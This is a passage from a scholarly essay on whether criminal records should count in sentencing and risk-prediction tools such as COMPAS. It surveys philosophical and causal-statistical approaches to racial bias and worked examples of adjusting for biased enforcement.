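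Suppose Aliyah competes for a job with someone equally badly off, who lacks the same skills because of a childhood illness, and the employer can favour only one of them. If Aliyah has the stronger claim because her disadvantage came from injustice, Hellman is right that something is missing from Eidelson's account. If their claims are equal, concern for the worse off is enough. The corresponding question for a court is whether a thief who lost his job to discrimination should get a shorter sentence than an equally poor thief who lost his when a flood destroyed the factory. It is hard to see why the flood victim should serve longer, at least when the court had no part in the discrimination.

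### Proportionality

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen reaches a similar conclusion in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* He argues that a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains the intuitions better, perhaps together with a duty not to implicate oneself in injustice. This duty is narrower than Eidelson's general concern for the worse off because it applies only when the person's disadvantage is unjust. Unlike Hellman's principle, it can apply even when the decision-maker doesn't act because of the injustice or its effects.

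The two duties can favour different defendants. Suppose a woman is poor because employers discriminated against her, and she also has an old conviction for drunk driving. If the discrimination didn't contribute to the conviction, Hellman's principle gives a court no reason to ignore it. Lippert-Rasmussen's duty does give the court a reason for leniency, because a longer sentence would harm someone who is already unjustly badly off. Suppose instead that a man stole as a teenager because of similar discrimination but has since become rich. Hellman's principle may still protect him because his record came from injustice, but Lippert-Rasmussen's duty doesn't if he is no longer worse off than he should be.

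A court would also need different evidence for each duty. To apply Hellman's principle, it would have to find out why the defendant committed a crime years ago. To apply Lippert-Rasmussen's duty, it would need to know how badly off the defendant is now and whether that is unjust. This is still difficult, but it depends less on reconstructing an old crime.

In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, a paper on risk tools such as COMPAS, Lippert-Rasmussen distinguishes Hellman's principle, the duty not to compound injustice, from what he calls the proportionality duty. On a natural reading, the proportionality duty is a duty not to burden a person out of proportion to what they should have to bear, whatever the decision-maker's reasons. He argues that some of the appeal of Hellman's principle comes from this other duty and so doesn't count in the principle's favor.

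Lippert-Rasmussen's main objection is that someone can compound an injustice without showing disrespect, and that the proportionality duty then fully explains whatever is wrong with the action. A judge might tell Aliyah that the state failed her, regret having to count her conviction, and add six months because she seems likely to steal again. The judge shows her no disrespect, so if the sentence is still wrong, Lippert-Rasmussen would say it is because it puts too great a burden on her.

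He also points out that the duty not to compound injustice comes in several versions, some of which risk tools rarely violate. For example, a version that prohibited only using the injustice itself as a reason would apply to Amy's insurer but seldom to a score based on prior convictions. Hellman avoids this result by extending the duty to the effects of injustice, a step Eidelson rejects.

### Discrimination by proxy

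A different complaint is that counting the record is a way of counting race. Whether this is true depends on what makes something a proxy for race. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) compares three kinds of answer.

The strict definition of a proxy resembles a proposal by the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz. In their example, the law bars a life insurer from using genetic information, but the insurer's algorithm uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it indicates who is likely to have the genes, so it is a proxy for them. Hellman objects that this definition misses redlining by zip code, because zip codes also indicate wealth and so would help predict who repays a loan even among people of the same race.

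Another kind of answer depends on why the two traits are connected. On this definition, a zip code is a proxy for race if a history of discrimination explains why people of different races live in different places. But it doesn't cover the Facebook group, since people with a genetic disease might join one even in a society that had never mistreated them. A third answer, which the US Supreme Court adopted in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), depends on intention. Massachusetts gave veterans preference for state jobs when 97.7 per cent of veterans were men. On this view, veteran status is a proxy for sex only if the state chose it to favour men.

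Even if convictions aren't a proxy for race under the strict definition, they can be under the historical definition, to the extent that injustice explains why records differ by race. Under the Court's definition, they are a proxy only if lawmakers used them to target a race. Harcourt's statement that criminal history has become a proxy for race could therefore be true under one definition and false under another.

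Hellman argues that the right choice between these definitions depends on why using race is wrong, not just on the meaning of the word "proxy". Calling something a proxy for race means saying that people should treat its use like the use of race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, also argues that the choice is moral and political, not technical, and adds that courts choose inconsistently. For example, courts have called location and ancestry proxies for race but declined to call a pending criminal charge one.

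In *Learning to Discriminate*, Davies and Douglas (2020) assess sentencing tools using several theories of why discrimination is wrong. They use "proxy" more loosely than the strict definition, to mean any combination of facts that captures some of the correlation between race and measured reoffending. A perfect proxy captures all of it, so telling the tool a defendant's race would not change any risk rating. They think a machine-learning tool with enough data might find a perfect proxy even if its designers left race out. Traditional tools usually contain only an imperfect one.

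Suppose discrimination is wrong because it penalises people for things they can't control. Davies and Douglas point out that risk prediction tools all do this by using factors such as age or parents' crimes, so leaving out race makes no clear difference. A tool could use only facts such as marital status and the person's own offences, but they know of no widely used tool that does.

If discrimination is wrong because of its results, a perfect proxy for race is as bad as race itself in most respects, because both produce the same ratings. The proxy might be less humiliating, since defendants may not know that the tool has inferred their race. An imperfect proxy can be better or worse than a perfect one. If a group is poorer than others but has stronger family ties, a tool that measures poverty and ignores family ties will exaggerate the group's risk, and a perfect proxy would correct this.

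The difference is clearest if discrimination is wrong because it expresses disrespect. Davies and Douglas imagine that everyone in Springfield is white and hates the people of Shelbyville, a nearby town they have never visited. Then a man from Springfield visits and learns that everyone there is Black, because racism drove their ancestors out of Springfield. Once this becomes widely known, shunning Shelbyville takes on a racist meaning, even if the attitude behind it hasn't changed. If Shelbyville were only 55 per cent Black and Springfield 55 per cent white, the meaning would be much less clear. Davies and Douglas conclude that knowingly using a perfect proxy for an oppressed race could be as disrespectful as using race, at least if officials do nothing to reduce its effects.

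A criminal record alone is far from a perfect proxy for race. In the example of groups A and B, two-thirds of the people with long records come from A, so a judge who guessed that a defendant with a long record came from A would be wrong one time in three. Counting convictions also has an obvious purpose unrelated to race. On Davies and Douglas's account, counting convictions is therefore less likely to express racial disrespect than using a tool that combines the record with hundreds of other facts and in effect works out the defendant's race.

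A risk tool that uses a perfect proxy for race is hard to classify. Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of their group, while indirect discrimination means a disparate impact without enough justification. In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (2025), Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that some discrimination is neither. They call it "non-direct" and think it includes important kinds of algorithmic discrimination and some decisions affected by implicit bias. The tool is a plausible example because it never receives a defendant's race but sorts people exactly as it would if it did. A rule that adds points for convictions fits more naturally under indirect discrimination, but it isn't discrimination if blame or public safety justifies the extra punishment.

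## Correcting the record for how it was produced

Someone can accept that past convictions are a fair reason for a longer sentence and still object that police record the same conduct more often in some groups than in others. On this view, a court may count the record once it has removed the influence of race, gender or income from it. People who defend the recidivist premium have reason to agree, because the premium should depend on what someone did and not on how heavily the police patrolled the area.

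In the example of groups A and B, with 1,000 people in each, suppose 200 of A's 600 long records exist only because of heavier enforcement. These 200 people behaved like people in B who have short records. If the court could identify them, it would give them 12 months each instead of 24, and the gap between the groups' average sentences would fall from 3.6 months to 1.2. The remaining 1.2 months would reflect a difference in conduct, since 400 people in A and 300 in B did enough to earn a long record.

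But nobody can tell which 200 they are. The court knows only that one in three of A's long records is due to enforcement and that a long record adds 12 months, so it takes 4 months off all 600 sentences. The gap again falls to 1.2 months. The correction is right on average, but the 200 still serve 20 months instead of 12, and the other 400 serve 4 months less than people in B who did the same things.

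This discount removes the influence of policing on which offences reach the record, but not any influence of poverty on whether people offend. Poverty may be why 400 people in A earned a long record, compared with 300 in B. Statisticians, computer scientists and economists have developed methods that remove different amounts of this influence.

### Neutralising race in a prediction

Most risk instruments leave race out. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, show that this can give the record too much weight. Suppose the chance of missing a court date depends on both record and race:

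risk = b₀ + b₁ × record + b₂ × race

If the designers drop race, the weight on the record changes from b₁ to b₁ + b₂ × α, where b₂ is the weight race had and α measures how strongly having a record is associated with being Black. The record absorbs some of race's predictive power. Yang and Dobbie call the extra weight a proxy effect, though the record isn't strictly a proxy because it is still predictive among people of the same race.

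In one hypothetical example, 80 per cent of 50 Black defendants have a record, as do 30 per cent of 50 white defendants. Among people of the same race, a record raises the chance of missing court by 54 percentage points. When the model omits race, the weight it gives a record rises to 71 points.

To remove the extra weight, they first fit the model with race included, so that the record's weight comes only from comparing defendants of the same race. To make predictions, they then replace each defendant's race with the same average value.

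| Model | Points added for a record | Average predicted risk, Black | Average predicted risk, white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 54 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Race left out | 71 | 67% | 32% | 35 |
| Race included, then neutralised | 54 | 64% | 37% | 27 |

Two people with the same record get the same prediction in the last row, as they do when the model leaves race out. The remaining gap arises in the same way as the one between A and B. A record adds 54 points and the shares of people with records differ by 50 percentage points, so the gap is half of 54, or 27 points.

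Yang and Dobbie also propose fitting the model on white defendants alone and applying it to everyone. In their example, a record then adds 67 points, which leaves a gap of 33, almost as large as when the model omits race.

Yang and Dobbie tested both methods on 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, all involving Black or white men who were free before trial. They predicted missed court dates, the only risk that state law let bail judges consider. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants of the same age with similar charges and histories. Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. Black defendants made up 63.6 per cent of those released with race in the model, 69.5 per cent with race left out and 70.4 per cent with race neutralised. They estimate that neutralising race instead of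 omitting it would have freed about 1,700 more Black defendants across the city. The rate of missed court dates among those released rose only from 8.38 to 8.40 per cent.

The benefit shrank as more people were released. At a 90 per cent release rate, neutralising race raised the Black share by only 0.05 points. At 70 per cent, the version fitted on white defendants slightly lowered it. These data needed little correction, because each earlier missed court date added about 2.4 points to the predicted risk whether or not the model included race. The effect could be larger for reoffending or sentencing, which the main analysis didn't cover.

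Neither method corrects a record that enforcement has inflated. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge this and know of no systematic way to correct such a record. They also know of no government that counts a prior conviction differently for Black and white offenders, as the 4-month discount does.

Neutralising group membership can even make such a problem slightly worse. Suppose that 60 per cent of people whose conduct earned a long record reoffend, that 30 per cent of everyone else does, and that researchers can measure reoffending accurately. In B, 60 per cent of people with long records reoffend. In A only 50 per cent do, because 200 of the 600 people with long records have them only because police caught them more often. A model that omits group adds 23 percentage points to predicted risk for a long record, while one that includes group and then neutralises it adds 25. The model that omits group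 gives records less weight, which partly allows for the lower reoffending rate among people with long records in A. A model fitted on B alone adds 30 points, as if A's inflated records were as informative as B's. If researchers measured reoffending by arrests, heavier enforcement would also raise A's reoffending figures and could hide the problem entirely.

The same steps can neutralise gender, or treat everyone as if they were, for example, white women. But a model that neutralises a trait still counts every conviction as it appears on the record.

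### Forbidding some causal paths

Causal methods can, in principle, correct the record itself. An analyst draws a diagram with arrows showing what affects what, then decides which routes from a group trait, such as race, to a risk score are acceptable.

The best-known standard is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. As Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, define it, a score is fair if, for every person in group g with observed facts x, and for every possible score y,

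P(Y₍g′₎ = y | x, g) = P(Y₍g₎ = y | x, g)

Here Y₍g₎ is the score the person would get as a member of g, and Y₍g′₎ is the score they would get as a member of another group. To calculate Y₍g′₎, the analyst uses the facts on file to estimate the person's unobserved characteristics, changes the group in the model, and updates everything that depends on group, including the record. If the analyst held the record fixed, any tool that ignored race would pass.

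In the enforcement example, there is a one-in-three chance that a man with a long record in A would have had a short record in B for the same conduct. The discounted sentence of 20 months is the average of 24 months, weighted at two-thirds, and 12 months, weighted at one-third. But the discount isn't counterfactually fair to any individual, because each man would have received either 24 or 12 months in B.

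Other standards divide the difference in scores between groups into parts, and Rho and colleagues use three. In the formulas below, R₍g₎ is the record a person would have as a member of group g, and each probability is the chance of a given score.

- The direct effect changes the person's group but leaves the record as it was: P(Y₍g′, R₍g₎₎) − P(Y₍g₎).
- The indirect effect keeps the person's group but substitutes the record they would have had in the other group: P(Y₍g, R₍g′₎₎) − P(Y₍g₎).
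- The spurious effect compares people who really belong to different groups, as if all of them belonged to g: P(Y₍g₎ | g′) − P(Y₍g₎ | g). It comes from things that affect both group and score, such as birthplace.

The direct and indirect effects are both path-specific effects, meaning the part of a trait's influence that travels along chosen arrows in a causal diagram. A court could accept poverty's effect on the record through conduct but reject its effect through policing. It would need data that distinguish the two, which a file listing only convictions doesn't provide.

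In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Niki Kilbertus and colleagues frame the choice in terms of resolving variables, which are variables that the group trait affects in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some path runs from the trait to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. In the Berkeley admissions case, an analyst who accepts women's choices of department as non-discriminatory would treat department as a resolving variable. If the criminal record is a resolving variable, the whole 3.6-month gap between A and B is acceptable. Otherwise, any part of the gap that group membership causes is unacceptable.

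Hidden causes make these effects harder to separate. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) gives the example of predicting prison sentences from data that omit housing, family background and birthplace. Any of these could be connected to race and also affect the sentence, so the data no longer determine how much of the racial difference in sentences follows each causal path. Schröder and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest values each effect could take, given an assumed limit on the strength of the hidden causes. The range widens as that limit rises, and someone has to choose the limit from outside knowledge or a rule of thumb. Court files often contain little about a defendant's income or home life, so this problem is likely to be serious for sentencing.

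### Two causal diagrams for COMPAS

Two recent analyses of the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, used very different causal diagrams. Rho and colleagues reduced each variable to two values, such as whether a person had more than two prior offences and whether their risk score was above 5. An algorithm found the diagrams that fitted the data, and the researchers used background assumptions to choose one. The chosen diagram has no arrows from race to the record, the charge or the score. Unobserved common causes account for the connections instead.

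Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to score above 5. Because the causal diagram has no path from race to the score, the direct and indirect effects are zero by construction and the whole 25 points count as spurious. COMPAS therefore meets the standard of counterfactual fairness for race, but Rho and colleagues argue that spurious effects should count as unfair too, since a tool might in effect infer where someone lives and penalise them for it. Their paper opens with a different, illustrative diagram that does have an arrow from race to prior record, to represent judges who treat Black defendants more strictly.

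In *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026) assumed that race affects age, prior offences and the charge. Their method alters each non-white defendant's characteristics one at a time, in the assumed causal order, just enough to match the distribution among white defendants. It then estimates how much the predicted rate of reoffending would change. They attributed about two-thirds of the racial difference in reoffending to these characteristics, with prior offences and the charge contributing most.

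The size of that share depended heavily on which of six methods Fernandes Machado and colleagues applied to the same data. Giving non-white defendants the mediating characteristics of white defendants was estimated to lower reoffending by as much as 9 percentage points under one method, leave it unchanged under another, and raise it by 4 points under a third. The researchers decline to interpret their result as an effect of race, because unobserved factors may be connected to both race and the mediators.

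The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable, because one compares COMPAS scores between Black defendants and everyone else, while the other compares reoffending between white and non-white defendants. But in both, the arrows in the diagram make a large difference to the results. A court that wanted to remove race's influence through the record would have nothing to remove under the first diagram but could have a great deal under the second, so defence lawyers and prosecutors could each cite a published diagram in support.

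### When a causal link is harmless

Even a correct diagram wouldn't show which links are unfair. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, propose a test based on the principle that nobody should face a higher risk of wrongful classification because of a protected or socially important characteristic. They apply it to trials, where the errors are convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty.

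The word "because" distinguishes this from a comparison of error rates. In an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, a perfectly accurate system gives each person a score equal to their chance of being guilty and convicts anyone above 50 per cent. One room holds ten people with scores of 90 per cent and ten with 10 per cent. Another holds ten with 60 per cent and ten with 40 per cent. Each room should contain about ten innocent people, but the system convicts one of them in the first room and four in the second. Nobody in the second room has a complaint, because moving to the first room wouldn't have changed their score.

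Equal error rates can also hide unfairness. Di Bello and colleagues imagine a jury biased against Black defendants and prosecutors who bring even weak cases against Black people but only strong ones against white people. The weak cases add many obviously innocent Black defendants, whom even this jury acquits, so it could convict the same share of innocent defendants of each race. The jury would still treat a Black defendant worse than a white defendant in the same position.

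Di Bello and colleagues also distinguish diagnostic evidence, such as fingerprints, which the crime itself produces, from predictive evidence, such as a violent childhood, which makes a crime more likely. Suppose discrimination makes some people poor and poverty leads some of them to burgle houses. If courts convict only on fingerprints, discrimination affects who gets convicted, but their principle counts this as harmless because an innocent person from the same background faces no added risk of conviction. It is no longer harmless if courts also treat poverty as evidence of guilt, because discrimination then raises that risk for innocent poor people.

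A criminal record can be either kind of evidence, depending on its use. When a court counts a conviction as proof of past conduct, it relies on evidence that the earlier offence produced. The 400 people in A whose conduct earned a long record have no complaint under this principle, even if poverty contributed to that conduct. The other 200 do have a complaint, because people who behaved the same way in B have short records. When a court uses the record to predict a new crime, the evidence is predictive. People in A who will never reoffend are then more likely to be rated high risk, and if group membership caused their longer records, the principle counts against the rating. So the same conviction could be acceptable as a measure of blame but not of risk. Applying the principle to sentencing and risk prediction extends it beyond its original purpose, since Di Bello and colleagues leave open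 whether it applies outside trials.

### Ranking people within their circumstances

The economist John Roemer's theory of equal opportunity goes further by also adjusting for the effect of circumstances on conduct. In *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), Roemer divides the causes of how people fare into circumstances, for which society doesn't hold them responsible, and effort, for which it does. People who share the same circumstances form a type. Since circumstances also affect how hard people try, Roemer measures effort by rank within each type. A student who works harder than 80 per cent of students from poor families counts as making the same effort as one who works harder than 80 per cent of students from rich families, even if the second studies for more hours.

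Roemer's own examples don't include criminal records, but his theory can be extended to them. A court would group people by circumstances, rank them by record within each group, and give the same sentence to people with the same rank. Suppose the 30 per cent with the longest records in each group get 24 months and everyone else gets 12. All 300 people with long records in B then get 24 months, but only half of the 600 in A do. Both groups average 15.6 months, so the gap between their average sentences disappears.

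It disappears because this rule treats the entire difference between the groups as the result of circumstance. But in the enforcement example, 400 people in A did enough to earn a long record. At least 100 of them now get the sentence for a short record, while everyone in B who did the same gets 24 months.

The political philosopher Brian Barry objected to Roemer that effort deserves full credit even when circumstances encouraged it. The usual example is students whose parents push them to work hard. Ranking them only against each other makes long hours of study look ordinary, although they still did the work. The parallel objection for crime is that a burglary harms the household just as much when many of the burglar's neighbours also burgle houses. Ranking would also make a man's sentence depend on other people's behaviour, because if his neighbours committed more crimes, his record would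 rank lower and his sentence might get shorter.

Roemer can reply that holding people to the same absolute standard rewards those who found it easy to meet. This is somewhat persuasive when hunger or homelessness makes the law harder to obey, but much less so for gender. Men have more convictions than women, so ranking men only against men might treat a man with three convictions like a woman with one. Few people would accept that being male excuses the other two. Roemer lets each society decide which circumstances count, so a court could include childhood poverty and leave out gender, but whoever chooses the circumstances then decides how much of the gap between groups to remove.

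### Who decides which influences to remove

The same complaint applies to the other methods, because each must first assume an answer to the disputed question of whether a record shaped by race, gender and income is a fair ground for a sentence. An analyst who uses causal paths has to label the record as resolving or not. Yang and Dobbie try to avoid such labels, which they consider ad hoc, by removing every proxy effect, whichever fact it comes through. But they describe the gaps that remain as "by definition, not unwarranted". Under that definition, whatever the record predicts within each race is acceptable, including the part that comes from heavier enforcement.

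The objection shows that statistics can't replace an argument about fairness, but it doesn't defeat the case for correction. There is a reason to correct for enforcement without also correcting for poverty. If a conviction matters because of what a person did, differences in police attention cause errors in measuring that conduct, and even a strong defender of the premium should want those errors removed. Removing the effect of poverty on the conduct itself would require the further view that deprivation reduces blame.

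The methods also make disagreements easier to find. Two judges who both call the record fair might learn that only one of them would accept a path through police patrols. A court still needs data on conduct that don't come from the police, and the methods don't establish how good those data are.

### Whether race is a separate cause

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject a more basic assumption of the causal diagrams, that sex is a trait that exists on its own and then produces social effects. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020), they argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society, so an analyst cannot change the arrow from sex to, say, occupation and leave the meaning of "sex" intact. Kohler-Hausmann had made a similar argument about race in 2019.

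If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, it may be a mistake to ask what record a Black defendant would have had if he had been white and otherwise the same. Heavy policing, segregated housing and suspicion from strangers may be part of what being Black means in the United States, so a man without them would differ in more than one trait. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace causal diagrams with an account of the features that make up a social group, so that people can argue directly about whether it is fair to act on those features.

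This is a serious problem for counterfactual fairness, which depends on changing a person's group and recalculating the rest of their life. It also helps explain why researchers can draw such different diagrams of the same defendants. Correcting for enforcement requires a smaller hypothetical change. A court can ask whether the same conduct would have led to a conviction in a district with half as many patrols, without imagining the defendant as a member of another race, and a police chief could change the number of patrols. Income is also easier to treat as a cause than race, since a government can give people money and see whether they get fewer convictions.

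A correction based only on the number of patrols would miss some injustices, such as officers treating Black and white people differently on the same street.

### Treating people by race

The 4-month discount depends on the defendant's group. If the groups are races, many people will reject the discount for that reason alone, and it may also be unlawful.

Purves and Davis consider a similar case in *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* Two men, one Black and one white, each have two convictions for drug possession and six points from other factors. Because police target Black people more for drug arrests, the instrument adds one point per conviction for the Black man and two for the white man. The white man scores ten, which is the high-risk threshold, and the Black man scores eight.

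Purves and Davis call this using separate tracks, in which race changes how much weight a fact gets. The alternative is separate cut points, in which the tool scores everyone the same way but a Black defendant needs a higher score to count as high risk. Hellman argued in 2020 that tracks are easier to defend legally because race only helps to decide which other facts to use, so that its effect on the defendant is remote and the tool doesn't generalise about a race. Purves and Davis disagree on both points. In their example, race alone explains the difference between the two labels, and the tool has to rely on a generalisation about how often Black people with a given history reoffend.

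They also draw a moral distinction between setting different cut points for each race and using separate prediction tracks. If the cut point were higher for Black defendants, every white defendant who won't reoffend would be less likely to be wrongly labeled high-risk under that cut point than under their own. Separate tracks needn't have that result. If housing problems predict reoffending only among white people, and leaving school early predicts it only among Black people, separate tracks could reduce mistakes in both groups. Whether a white defendant would prefer the Black track would then depend on their history.

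But separate cut points don't necessarily leave white defendants worse off than before. A court can rate any number of defendants low-risk, whereas a hiring preference gives one applicant a job that another would have had. Purves and Davis therefore leave open whether the difference between separate tracks and separate cut points determines which is permissible.

The 4-month discount has the same main drawback as separate cut points, since everyone in B with a long record would prefer A's rule. It also has the same main defence, that nobody in B serves longer than before. That defence fails if the court keeps total prison time the same, since everyone would then have to serve an extra 1.2 months to make up for the discount. The people in B who did the same things as the 400 could also object that they serve 4 months more solely because of their group. Yang and Dobbie's method avoids this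 complaint because it uses race to set the weights but never to distinguish two people with the same record. For the same reason, it can't give a conviction less weight in the group where enforcement inflated records.

A court might avoid sentencing by race if it discounted the convictions that depend most on enforcement. Suppose 300 of the long records would be short without convictions for drug possession, and 240 of them are in A, including all 200 that are long only because of heavier enforcement. If the court ignored possession convictions for everyone, those 300 people would get 12 months. The average sentence would fall to 16.3 months in A and 14.9 in B. The gap of 1.4 months is slightly larger than the 1.2 months under the group discount, but none of the 200 would serve extra time because of heavier enforcement, and nobody's sentence would depend on race.

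The drawback is that 100 people who did enough to earn a long record, 40 in A and 60 in B, would also get 12 months. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what they did. A court could more easily overlook repeated drug possession than repeated burglary. The rule would also work only if police detect possession much less evenly than the offences it still counts.

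## Keeping the record but changing what a score leads to

Some scholars would estimate risk as accurately as possible, usually with the record included, and change what happens to people who score high. They think a high score does no harm until someone acts on it, so correcting the inputs, for example by ignoring possession convictions, misses the main issue.

### Prediction as a mirror

Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, compares prediction to a mirror of the past. Anyone who predicts crime, by computer or intuition, assumes that the facts associated with crime in the past will be associated with it again. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the past, a tool that predicts arrests well will predict more of them for Black people. Removing inputs that correlate with race can't prevent this without making the tool worse at predicting arrests, because the facts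 that predict an arrest are more common in the group with more arrests.

Removing race from a risk tool can also backfire. When Mayson was a public defender in New Orleans, police arrested Black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests showed only that a Black man lived there. Police rarely arrested white men, so three arrests were a much worse sign in a white man. A tool that ignores race gives both men the same score, which overstates the Black man's risk relative to the white man's. Race-neutralising models have the same problem because they give equal records equal weight.

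A designer could instead adjust the scores until both groups have equal error rates. To undo biased policing this way, the designer must know how much it distorted the data, and hardly anyone does. If the groups really offend at different rates, equal error rates can still leave one group with more errors. In the example of A and B, where 480 people in A and 390 in B reoffend, a tool that misses half the reoffenders in each group misses 240 in A and 195 in B. If the groups are races, people of A's race suffer more of the crimes the tool missed, because most crime happens between people of the same race.

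Equal error rates also tend to require different cutoffs for different groups. With a cutoff of 15 per cent for white defendants and 25 per cent for Black defendants, someone with a 20 per cent chance of rearrest counts as high risk only if he is white. Mayson argues that such a tool no longer measures risk, because it classifies equally risky people differently. This is a good objection to adjusting the score, but a weaker one when a court leaves the score alone and acts on it differently.

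Mayson doesn't think courts should abandon the tools either, because judges who predict by intuition rely on the same records and nobody can inspect their reasoning. It's less clear whether the tools are more accurate than judges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, describes a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues of the bail tool PSA. The tool's recommendations wrongly treated more people as likely reoffenders than judges did on their own.

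### What to predict, and what to do about it

Mayson would first change the outcome tools predict. Most predict any arrest, even for offences too minor to justify detaining anyone. A tool should predict the harm officials want to prevent, such as violence. But violent crime is rare, and arrests measure it imperfectly. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission concluded that it couldn't predict violence accurately enough to give judges the scores. Mayson thinks officials in that position should stop predicting rather than switch to an outcome that is easier to measure.

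Mayson would also change the response to risk. Blame for what someone chose to do can justify punishment, but an estimate of what will happen if nobody intervenes can't justify it by itself. The response to risk should be whatever prevents the harm with the least burden, including the burden on the person judged risky. Since poverty and segregation produce much of the risk, locking people up for it adds to their disadvantage. By default, she would ask what the person needs to stay out of trouble, such as housing, work, drug treatment or a driving licence. She would still allow detention for the few who pose an acute threat.

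Mayson's main example is a federal court programme in Philadelphia called Supervision to Aid Reentry, which accepts only people leaving prison with a medium or high risk of violent crime. Judges ask participants how the court can help, and a team of officials and volunteers finds them homes, jobs and counselling. Over eleven years, 15 per cent of participants were arrested again or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8 per cent of similar people outside the programme. Some of that difference may come from who took part. Mayson, who once volunteered there, acknowledges that there is little evidence about which responses to individual risk work, but says the same of electronic monitoring and other restraints.

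### The same score used in two ways

Suppose an instrument again rates everyone with a long record as high risk, which means 600 people in A and 300 in B. A court could respond to that rating by adding a year in prison, offering voluntary help, or ordering help under supervision. Suppose a quarter of those under supervision break a rule and spend six months in custody. The table shows the average extra months in custody across all 1,000 people in each group.

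| What a high-risk rating leads to | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year more in prison | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Voluntary help | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help under supervision | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The instrument makes the same mistakes in every row. It rates 240 people in A and 120 in B as high risk although they won't reoffend. In the first row, each of them loses a year. In the second, each is offered help they may not need, at public expense.

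Help could also narrow the gap in reoffending between the groups. If it lowered the rate among high-risk people from 60 to 50 per cent, overall reoffending would fall from 48 to 42 per cent in A and from 39 to 36 per cent in B. The gap would shrink from 9 points to 6, and a tool built on the new data would predict a smaller difference. Mayson hopes for this in the long term, but it depends on the help working. Prison would stop most high-risk people from committing crimes outside for a year, which voluntary help can't guarantee.

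The third row shows why critics see supervision as a form of control. A supervised person can go to prison for something that isn't a crime, such as missing an appointment, and time in custody for a violation can add criminal history points to an old conviction. Even the Philadelphia programme has sanctions. Mayson also warns about "focused deterrence", in which police offer social support to the people most likely to be involved in violence and threaten them with harsher punishment for small offences. She writes that the support tends to get lost in practice.

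How much control is acceptable depends on what it replaces. Supervision with a one-in-four chance of six months in custody is better for someone than another year in prison, but worse than release without conditions unless the help is worth more to them than that risk. New York City's pretrial programme keeps the burden low, with weekly to monthly check-ins and voluntary referrals to social services. A court that wanted to support people without controlling them would have to go further and let them refuse the help without penalty.

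### Tools built for another purpose

*Punishing Risk* (Collins, 2018) explains that researchers developed many risk tools for a supportive purpose, to help prison and probation officials decide how to rehabilitate people after sentencing. The manual for one such tool, the LSI-R, says it should not be used to help set a just penalty. Collins calls the use of these tools in sentencing "off-label", the medical term for prescribing a drug for a condition that regulators haven't approved it to treat.

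The change of purpose matters because a fact that justifies helping someone can be a bad reason to imprison him. If a man left school early, a probation officer may sensibly offer him classes. But a judge may send him to prison partly because the same fact raised his score, although it has nothing to do with blame. Collins also points out that these tools count the risk of any offence, however minor, so sentencing by them could increase imprisonment, which their supporters hope to reduce.

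A tool designed for one purpose may also suit another use in court, just as a drug can turn out to work for a second condition, but someone has to test it for that use. A study showing that a score predicts rearrest doesn't show that a longer sentence is the right response. Pennsylvania's designers were more cautious and intended their proposed score only to identify defendants about whom the judge should order a fuller report.

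### Accurate estimates, different thresholds

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue more generally in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a concern for fairness should never change how a designer estimates an outcome, only how a decision-maker uses the estimate. Suppose a court decides to detain 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and wants to prevent as much crime as it can. It should detain the riskiest 100 in each group, so it needs the best available estimate of each person's risk. If it thought detaining 80 from A and 120 from B would be fairer, it would need the same estimates and would only change the cutoffs.

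The best estimate may use race. In an example from college admissions, Kleinberg and colleagues found that including variables such as race could improve both efficiency and equity. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues extend the argument to biased data in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020). They argue that a designer who cares about equity would still use such data in the same way.

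The argument depends on the tool predicting the right thing. The best estimate of who will be arrested differs from the best estimate of who will commit a crime, and moving a group's cutoff can't correct how the tool ranks people within that group. Different cutoffs for different races also treat equally risky people differently. The economists leave open how much weight a court should give to equity, so their argument doesn't determine where the cutoffs should be.

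*Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (Huq, 2019) proposes judging a tool by its long-run effect on racial stratification, meaning the ranking of races by wealth, opportunity and social standing. The test is whether using the tool harms a disadvantaged racial group more than it benefits that group. Benefits include the crimes it prevents, most of which would have had victims of the same race. Harms include the effects on people who are not before the court, such as prisoners' children. About one in four Black children has a parent who goes to prison, and Huq cites research linking a parent's imprisonment to a 49 per cent rise in infant mortality among Black families, with no similar rise among white families.

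These wider costs can justify different thresholds. Detention is worthwhile when

chance of the crime × harm of the crime > direct cost of detention + wider cost to family and community

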